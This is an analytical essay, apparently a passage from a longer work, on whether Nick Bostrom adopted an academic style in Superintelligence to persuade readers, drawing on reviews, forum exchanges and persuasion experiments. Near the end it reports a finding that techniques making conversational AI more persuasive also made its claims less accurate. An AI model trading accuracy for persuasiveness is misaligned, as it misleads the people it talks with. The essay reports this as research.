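In his case for journals, Muehlhauser advised the institute to express its ideas in the vocabulary academics already used. In his paper on extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky had written "spread" where a philosopher would write "uncertainty", and "muddle" for "inconsistency". Replacing these words would be cosmetic, but other changes would affect the argument. Yudkowsky imagined somebody who wants a diamond and picks box A when the diamond is in box B, and said that in one sense this person wants box B. A philosopher would say that the person wants the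 diamond as an end and box A only as a means, so better information would correct the choice. Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" both for this kind of correction and for changes in what people want as an end, for instance if they had grown up differently. Muehlhauser thought the usual vocabulary would have kept the two ideas separate. A writer who adopts academic prose to look respectable may therefore also improve the argument, and might find it hard to say afterwards whether the reason was respectability or the better argument.

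Yudkowsky doubted the effort was worthwhile. He suggested that once a journal article had allowed academics to discuss an idea "without losing face", somebody would have to write a second essay for people who wanted to understand it. Muehlhauser asked whether Bostrom's articles needed such rewriting, and Yudkowsky conceded, "Bostrom writes clearly." But he thought philosophers were the wrong audience, and that the institute needed to reach the general public and competent AI researchers. He said that he and Carl Shulman were the only people there who could write such papers, and that he was busy with a book.

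In his case against journals, Muehlhauser also suggested that it would be easier to collaborate with and "greatly influence" academics who had already done what academia requires, as Shulman was doing. A commenter asked whether this meant a division of labour, with Bostrom's institute writing for journals and the Singularity Institute not. Another thought it was risky to ignore status games. A third saw a benefit unrelated to status, because peer reviewers stop authors from misdescribing their opponents or citing earlier work selectively. Informal writing could reach philosophers too. One commenter had just read a dissertation from Rutgers, which has one of the top-ranked philosophy departments. Its author named three inspirations: John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and *Creating Friendly AI*.

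In 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that one purpose of the papers was to "Grab some prestige and credibility". He thought the recent paper "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" looked "much less crankish" than *Creating Friendly AI*. He noticed that producing original research had not occurred to him as a reason to write them. But he also valued papers because they forced him to write clearly, and he complained that every other paragraph of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate had five possible meanings.

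Vance suspected that people who refused to read anything without peer review would keep ignoring the institute for other reasons. Vance also pointed out that academic prestige comes mainly from belonging to an elite university, and most of the institute's people didn't belong to one. Bostrom did, so he had less need than they did to make his writing look respectable.

These exchanges show that people near Bostrom treated register as a choice, weighed its effect on their reputation, and thought he already wrote the right way. They do not show why he wrote that way. His admirers could value his style for its effect on academics even if he had never considered that effect himself.

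### What Bostrom said about respectability and readers

Bostrom's clearest statement about respectability concerns the World Transhumanist Association, which he and David Pearce founded in 1998. One aim, he wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), was a "more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism", free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in earlier gatherings. He also thought that the best discussions on transhumanist mailing lists had been, in some respects, well ahead of anything in print. So by 2005 he believed that good ideas were circulating in places academics did not respect, and he had already tried to address this. But he did not say that prose was the remedy, and a movement can also become more respectable by dropping its worst ideas.

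Bostrom told Khatchadourian in 2015 that the subject had traditionally been "occupied by cranks", and gave the example of a retired physicist who can no longer do serious work and so writes a popular book. He thought academics had stayed away for fear of being associated with "flaky, crackpot type of things". That belief would give him good reason to avoid sounding like a crank. But he was explaining why there had been so little serious research, and his complaint about the cranks was that they lacked rigour, which a change of tone would not fix. Khatchadourian sensed an argument beneath the book's map of scenarios, and "perhaps a fear of being forthright" about it, but Bostrom did not confirm this impression.

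Bostrom thought about audiences. As a graduate student, he took up stand-up comedy while considering how best to communicate. In 2015 Khatchadourian watched him address AI researchers at the Royal Society. Bostrom began by assuring them that he was not a Luddite and that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full potential. He avoided talking about existential risk, but still urged them to consider the danger of building an AI without thinking about its ethics.

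Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, describes much uglier evidence, an email Bostrom sent to a mailing list in 1996. In a discussion about offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that he had always liked "the uncompromisingly objective way of speaking", and that a correct statement appealed to him more if it sounded repugnant. His example was a racist claim about the intelligence of black people. He says he apologised within a day, and in 2023 he repudiated the email as "disgusting".

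The email shows that Bostrom already liked to state shocking things flatly when he was writing to a small group of fellow enthusiasts. It also shows that he knew how much wording matters, because he predicted that most people would take his example as an expression of hatred.

Since *Superintelligence* both raises an alarm and recommends calm, Fitch asked Bostrom which readers, and which responses from them, had shaped its "rhetorical calculus". Bostrom called the answer "somewhat complex". He listed his aims, but said he "didn't really have a target audience in mind" and had tried to lay out the issues as clearly as he could. When Fitch suggested that the book might have caused much more panic if readers had been able to picture its bleakest scenarios, Bostrom answered, "Panic is not what we need." He also worried that AI developers who felt cast as villains might band together and deny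 that there was any risk.

The worry about developers is the closest Bostrom came to giving a tactical reason for calm prose, but he voiced it after the book had succeeded, and he was discussing how the public conversation should continue, not how he had drafted his chapters. Fitch also asked whether he had deliberately made different arguments for different audiences, using cosmic resources to appeal to scientists and entrepreneurs and his essay "Letter from Utopia" to appeal to artists and intellectuals. Bostrom neither confirmed nor denied this. He said that people should think about big things as carefully as they do about small ones.

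### Other explanations

The simplest rival explanation is Bostrom's philosophical training. The adviser who kept writing "not clear" on his papers had probably taught him to define his terms. Ough, who interviewed several of his colleagues, describes him as turning vague concepts into categories, like a cartographer mapping an unknown continent. Bostrom also used much the same style in a transhumanist journal, where he had little need to persuade anyone. But training cannot be the whole explanation, because he had also published a fable about a dragon and a rhapsodic letter from the future. He therefore chose the register of *Superintelligence*, though perhaps only because it suited the subject.

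His publisher's expectations explain less of the style. A university press expects references, and its editors may have shaped the notes or the chapter titles. But the publisher also wanted to sell the book to the public, and its description of the book as an "utterly engrossing journey" doesn't suggest that it wanted more qualifications. Bostrom was already writing this way before he had a contract for the book. His institute didn't put much pressure on him to write academically either. Niel Bowerman, its former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

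Real uncertainty explains the hedges well. Bostrom told Fitch that he would use a more rigorous method, perhaps even a mathematical one, if he knew of any, and that on some of these questions he had only "plausibility judgments". An author in that position should often write "probably". But uncertainty does not explain the tables, the coined names or the principles printed under their own headings, which make the subject look more settled.

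In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wrote for an earlier version of himself. He wanted a book he "would have enjoyed reading", and he admitted that this "could prove a narrow demographic". An author trying to persuade a wide audience would be unlikely to write for so few readers, though the remark may be partly a joke.

If Bostrom wrote whatever would have convinced his younger self, he was still choosing his prose to persuade. But he would have been using only methods that had worked on him, which is much more honest than using ones he could see through. He had other readers in mind by the time he wrote the preface, since he asked reviewers not to underestimate "the hostility of the terrain" he had crossed.

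*Superintelligence* contains some formality that adds nothing to the argument, such as an "if and only if" definition built from vague terms and a formula for the speed of takeoff that nobody could put numbers into. These passages could come from a wish to impress, but they could just as easily come from professional habit. Bernard Williams complained of much the same thing in philosophers who were not trying to warn anybody about anything.

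### A verdict on each claim

**The prose probably persuaded some people, but nobody has measured how many.** In the 2012 discussion, one reader said that Bostrom's papers had made him much more interested in the subject. Their peer review had impressed him, but he thought it mattered more that they were "clear, rigorous and self-contained". Muehlhauser named Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny as people who had come to the subject through Bostrom's article "Astronomical Waste". These accounts concern Bostrom's articles rather than *Superintelligence*, and the people in them were either already taking part in the discussion or picked by Muehlhauser as examples. Ough attributes the book's success partly to Bostrom's storytelling, which suggests a cause other than the academic style.

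**Bostrom very probably foresaw that a sober style would help his case, even if he did not expect a bestseller.** He had seen the power of wording in 1996 and had set out to make transhumanism academically respectable in 1998. On page 2 of *Superintelligence*, he complains about the connotations of "singularity". Somebody with this history had very likely noticed that academics listen more readily to people who write like academics.

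The evidence supports only a modest version of the claim that Bostrom chose his style in order to persuade. He wanted serious people to consider the danger, and he avoided at least some language that would have put them off. This was probably one of his reasons for writing as he did, alongside habit and a wish to be precise. It is an innocent reason, since wanting a fair hearing is different from wanting readers to overrate the evidence. His statements do not support the stronger accusation that he adopted the style mainly to make weak claims look well founded, and he had already been writing in much the same way for sixteen years. A discarded draft in Yudkowsky's style, with a note that it would frighten academics, would be good evidence for that accusation, but nobody has produced one.

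## What the style did to readers

Reviewers of *Superintelligence* disagreed about whether it was hard to read. Tom Chivers, in *The Telegraph*, called it "a damned hard read". A blogger who hoped the book would find a huge audience thought Bostrom's search for precision often made his style overly academic, and objected to unexplained words like "modulo", "percept" and "irenic". The science writer Brian Clegg said in July 2014 that the first few chapters were for everyone but the rest read more like a textbook, "particularly in its dogged detail". Aaron Hughey of Western Kentucky University, whose 2016 review in the Daily News was titled *'Superintelligence' an enjoyable read*, admitted that he had struggled with many sections, reread whole passages and looked up terms on Google.

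Other readers found the book clear. One reviewer called Chivers's remark "doltish" and found most of the chapters short and easy to digest. Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, wrote that the book "clearly sets out" the likely problems. Brundage, who had praised its clarity and rigour, thought it remained "highly tentative and caveated". Reviewers disagreed partly because they compared the book with different things. Brundage compared it with conference papers and edited volumes, while Hughey compared it with the work of Kurzweil, who he thought had a gift for explanation that Bostrom lacked.

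The difficult prose put off some readers but not others. Hughey enjoyed the book "immensely", and Clegg wanted every philosophy undergraduate to read it. PopMatters' headline, *There's a Perverse Thrill in Reading a Book*, suggests that the level tone did not make human extinction dull. But a blogger who read the book in 2016 to give the "scare-stories" their best chance of persuading him complained of "endless lists" of categories and needlessly abstract language. His eyes glazed over, and he thought science fiction had treated the subject more profoundly.

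Some reviewers resisted the authority that critics say the academic format confers. The reviewer who defended the book against Chivers thought the bibliography was almost its best part, but felt that the early chapters contained opinions, "some better supported than others". Yale Scientific's *Book Review* (2015) compared Bostrom's task to writing an owner's guide to the iPhone in 1850. Neil Lawrence, however, complained in his *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) that people quoted Bostrom "as gospel", though Bostrom was neither a social scientist nor a machine-learning researcher. Both observations could be accurate, since many people who quote a book haven't read it as closely as its reviewers.

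### What became of the hedges

Bostrom's hedges tended to disappear when other people summarised him. He had called catastrophe only a plausible default outcome. Brundage wrote that the default outcome "is likely to be catastrophic". Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On*, a sceptical retrospective from 2024, called it "(very likely) doom". Yale Scientific wrote of "our inevitable encounter" with superintelligence. The blogger who disliked the word "irenic" noticed that Bostrom was coy about whether doom was the default, but took the answer to be yes.

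These readers may have missed the hedges, or they may have noticed them and decided that Bostrom believed more than he wrote. That would be a reasonable reading of a book whose preface includes the sentence "Our fate would be sealed." But Quillette exaggerated in saying that he tends to give any argument leading to doom "infallible credence", since he writes that many of his own points are probably wrong.

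Brundage accused press articles of misstating the book's claims and cited two of them. Both headlines name Elon Musk but not Bostrom. Careful wording in a book can do little to stop journalists from misstating its claims when they are responding to a celebrity's remarks about it.

The book became a *New York Times* best-seller, as Khatchadourian reports, and Bill Gates and Musk recommended it. Neither fact shows how much the prose mattered, because readers were also responding to the argument, Oxford's name, recent progress in AI and the recommendations.

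### Experiments on stated uncertainty

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how the prose of *Superintelligence* affects readers. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other texts, and some of those studies compare the same information with and without hedges.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave a figure of 1,484,000 people. Some participants saw only the figure, and others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated their trust on scales from 1 to 7. The averages for all three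 topics were:

| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the drops in the bottom row were statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance. Across the four online experiments, the verbal statement lowered trust in the number by about 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. The range lowered trust by only 0.15 and 0.03, respectively. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate with a range. Neither addition significantly reduced trust.

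*Paper Summary* by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, concluded that expressing uncertainty to the public in numbers "is fine". Bostrom mostly expressed uncertainty in words, which did worse. But people expect an official statistic to be exact, whereas they presumably expect some doubt in a book about machines that do not exist. People are also right to trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain.

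The results give little evidence that admitting doubt wins trust. In the first experiment, people who saw the range trusted the writers almost exactly as much as people who saw no uncertainty. If the same holds for *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's hedges probably made his individual claims a little less convincing and had little effect on his credibility.

In the second experiment, Van der Bles and colleagues told different groups that a figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower. The groups did not differ significantly in how uncertain they thought the figure was. Bostrom said he had placed each "possibly" and "almost certainly" with care, but his readers may have missed some of these distinctions. They did have the advantage of being able to compare his qualifiers, whereas each participant saw only one phrase.

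Readers can also rely heavily on sentences that contain no hedge or booster. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the opening words of answers, supposedly from an AI called Marvin, to 106 hard questions about capital cities. Participants chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90 per cent of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it began with a plain "The answer is". When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time.

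This was a small study of trivia, and the participants had only the wording to go on. Still, it suggests that leaving out boosters like Good's "unquestionably" does not make a claim sound tentative. Readers may take a flat sentence such as "it is game over for humanity" as confident, especially if they have forgotten the "if" before it.

### Experiments with texts about AI risk

*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Alexander, 2016) reports a test of persuasion in which the blogger Scott Alexander asked about three thousand of his readers to take part. He assigned each of them one of five essays according to the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk: a popular one from the website Wait But Why, Alexander's own list of questions and answers, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, a placebo, discussed whether the world is a simulation. Alexander removed the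 authors' names, and 67 per cent of readers had no idea who had written theirs.

Readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a scale of 1 to 10, and about two-thirds of that increase remained a month later. The effects of the four AI essays differed significantly from that of the placebo, but not from one another. A commenter who went through the data found that 62 to 64 per cent of people who read an AI essay became more concerned, but so did 50 per cent of those who read the placebo, which means that some of the rise had nothing to do with the arguments.

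Cantor's essay, "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI", was the most academic in style. He said he didn't want readers to think "are you, like, a crazy person", a motive close to the one critics attribute to Bostrom. Several commenters found the essay dry, wordy or too technical, and one disliked being told that important people were worried. Another thought it sounded "sensible", and a third advised Cantor to study how Bostrom wrote clearly and still got into respectable publications. The essay initially persuaded readers about as well as the others did. Its effect shrank more than theirs over the following month, which Alexander attributed to noise.

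People's opinions of the prose were a poor guide to its effect. One commenter recalled that the Wait But Why essay had attracted the most dislike when the survey first appeared, but it was no less persuasive than the rest. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. With about 600 readers per essay, and assuming that ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, two essays would have had to differ by about 0.3 points, more than half the average gain, for the difference to be statistically significant. The essays also differed in length and content, and the readers were fans of Alexander's informal writing, most of whom already knew the subject fairly well.

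Specialists may prefer more technical writing than Bostrom's. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate eight texts and talks by how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. A series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, and "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, ranked last. The researchers commonly complained that the texts were too philosophical, too speculative or short of empirical evidence.

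This is some evidence against Bostrom's register, at least with that audience. But readers of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mentioned aligning AI with human goals and made no explicit claim about existential risk, so the researchers may have been rejecting Carlsmith's conclusion rather than his prose. They may also have been reacting to who the authors were. One reader proposed swapping the authors' names, and Gates replied that there was probably not enough time, money or access to researchers to try it. The ratings also did not measure whether anyone's beliefs had changed. Gates asked about that in a separate project, *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, and 51 per cent said five or six months later that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. However, that project studied conversations rather than written prose, and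 it had no comparison group.

Academic writers habitually raise objections to their own views, which may make their arguments less persuasive. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, Grace and Young (2024) polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each participant estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated again. In the first round, each argument had counterarguments listed under it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the main round, without counterarguments, 20 per cent of people raised their estimates and 15 per cent lowered them, and the average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points. Bostrom usually answers the objections he raises, so they may be less damaging than a bare list.

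The argument from expert opinion did worst in that poll. One reader suggested this was because the experts' estimate was about 5 per cent, lower than many participants' own. Grace and Young also included a control argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it among the most compelling, so these ratings may not be a good measure of whether an argument has persuaded anybody.

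More recent work has not filled the gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, noted a lack of data on which safety arguments experts found most plausible. The large experiments now test arguments written by AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covered more than 91,000 conversations with British adults and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, long discussions packed with information persuaded people most, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If the same is true of books, a mass of detail could persuade readers even where the details are weak, although a book, unlike a chatbot, cannot answer each person's doubts as they come up.

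### The sparrows on their own

Bostrom's opening fable about the owl is the least academic part of the book. In an online reading group, one reader praised it as a clean introduction for people who knew nothing about AI risk, then informally tested this by showing it to some acquaintances. Even though they could see the book's title, most didn't get close to the intended message. They were more likely to think the story was about the futility of bending nature to human whims.

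The reader did not say how many people took part, and acquaintances are not a random sample. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful about judging prose by its effect on people who already agree with it. Eden knew what the owl stood for and thought the fable "should be the end of the discussion", but it did not lead the acquaintances to discuss machines at all.

### A blunter book in 2025

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes related claims in short, confident prose full of parables. Its title is an unhedged conditional, like Good's 1965 sentence. Yudkowsky had defended asserting things plainly since 2008, and Soares gave his own reasons for doing so shortly before the book came out, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025).

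Soares argued that when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, listeners notice and treat it as shameful too. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

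Soares also thought that mild proposals make strong warnings look insincere. He cited SB 1047, a Californian bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and asked why its supporters were requesting paperwork if they really expected everyone to die. But a friend who had helped draft the bill concluded from its veto that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admitted that the episode could not settle which of them was right. In a footnote, he added that he was recommending courage in what people say, not a particular tone, and that apparent arrogance could cause a backlash.

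Soares's main evidence was the praise from advance readers. Of seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Soares acknowledged some of this filtering. The praise shows that a blunt book could win over some serious people, but not that they would have liked a cautious book less. In reply to the essay, one reader agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed, but thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when it was not obvious to the audience.

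In *The end is nigh*, a review for *The Spectator*, the journalist James Ball (2025) disliked almost everything about the book's manner and wrote that the parables had "all the verve and depth of a school play about road safety". One uses six pages about alien birds that keep stones in their nests to explain that an AI might have different values from people. In the middle of the book, an AI called Sable kills off humanity with a laboratory-made cancer. Ball noticed that sceptics in the stories tend to scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character shortly before dying horribly. Bostrom's story about sparrows has nearly the same plot but leaves out the ending.

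Ball praised the explanation of how current models work. His more serious objection was that the book skips the steps between those models and a machine that kills everyone, including why safeguards would inevitably fail. Bostrom devotes chapters to such steps. Confident prose may also have made the gap easier to see, because readers who have just seen the word "everyone" will look for an argument strong enough to support it. If the prose had been hedged, they might have mistaken the same gap for modesty.

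The two books are a poor test of style, because so much else differed:

- **AI itself.** In 2015 Khatchadourian could write that AI systems "can barely guide robots to open doors". By 2025 people had been using ChatGPT for nearly three years, and far fewer of them needed persuading that machines could become very capable.
- **The standing of the subject.** By 2025, Soares could point to Nobel laureates and heads of AI laboratories who shared the concern. Quillette credits Bostrom's book, more than any other, with moving it from "silly" to "serious". If so, the cautious book may have helped the blunt one to get a hearing.
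- **The claims.** Bostrom called catastrophe a plausible default and mainly asked for research. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that everyone would die, and wanted nuclear powers to threaten military strikes on countries that continued AI research.
- **The authors.** Bostrom was an Oxford professor. Ball introduced Yudkowsky partly through his Harry Potter fan fiction and some notorious admirers.
- **The campaign.** Soares asked supporters to order early so that the book would reach the best-seller lists.

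Soares recorded a friend's similar point in a footnote, that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

### How to separate style from content

Researchers could write two versions of Bostrom's argument that one project might pull ahead of the rest, one in his academic style and one in plain popular language, and randomly assign readers to one of them. Both versions would need the same premises, evidence and numerical probabilities, because deleting a "probably" changes the claim as well as the style. Independent judges who did not know the study's purpose could check that the content matched. Neither version would name an author.

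This would show whether academic prose persuades people, but not whether it persuades them for good reasons. To test that, the researchers would also need a flawed argument in both styles, perhaps one that asserts without support that rivals could not catch up. They would measure readers' concern before reading, after reading and a month later, and ask them to state the argument's conditions in their own words.

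Suppose, as an invented result, that concern rises by these amounts on a ten-point scale:

| | Sound argument | Flawed argument |
|---|---|---|
| Academic prose | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Popular prose | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Suppose academic prose added 0.1 points to readers' ratings of the sound argument and 0.3 to their ratings of the flawed one. That would support the charge that the style gives weak claims undeserved authority. A larger gain for the sound argument would instead favor Bostrom's defenders. If ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5, a study would need about 4,900 readers for each of the four versions, or nearly 20,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 0.2-point difference between the gains. Such a study would be expensive, but the 2025 experiments on political persuasion were larger.

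Even a study of that size would test only a few pages of a book that takes many hours to read. It would also have to use today's readers, who have talked to capable machines that readers in 2014 mostly knew from films.
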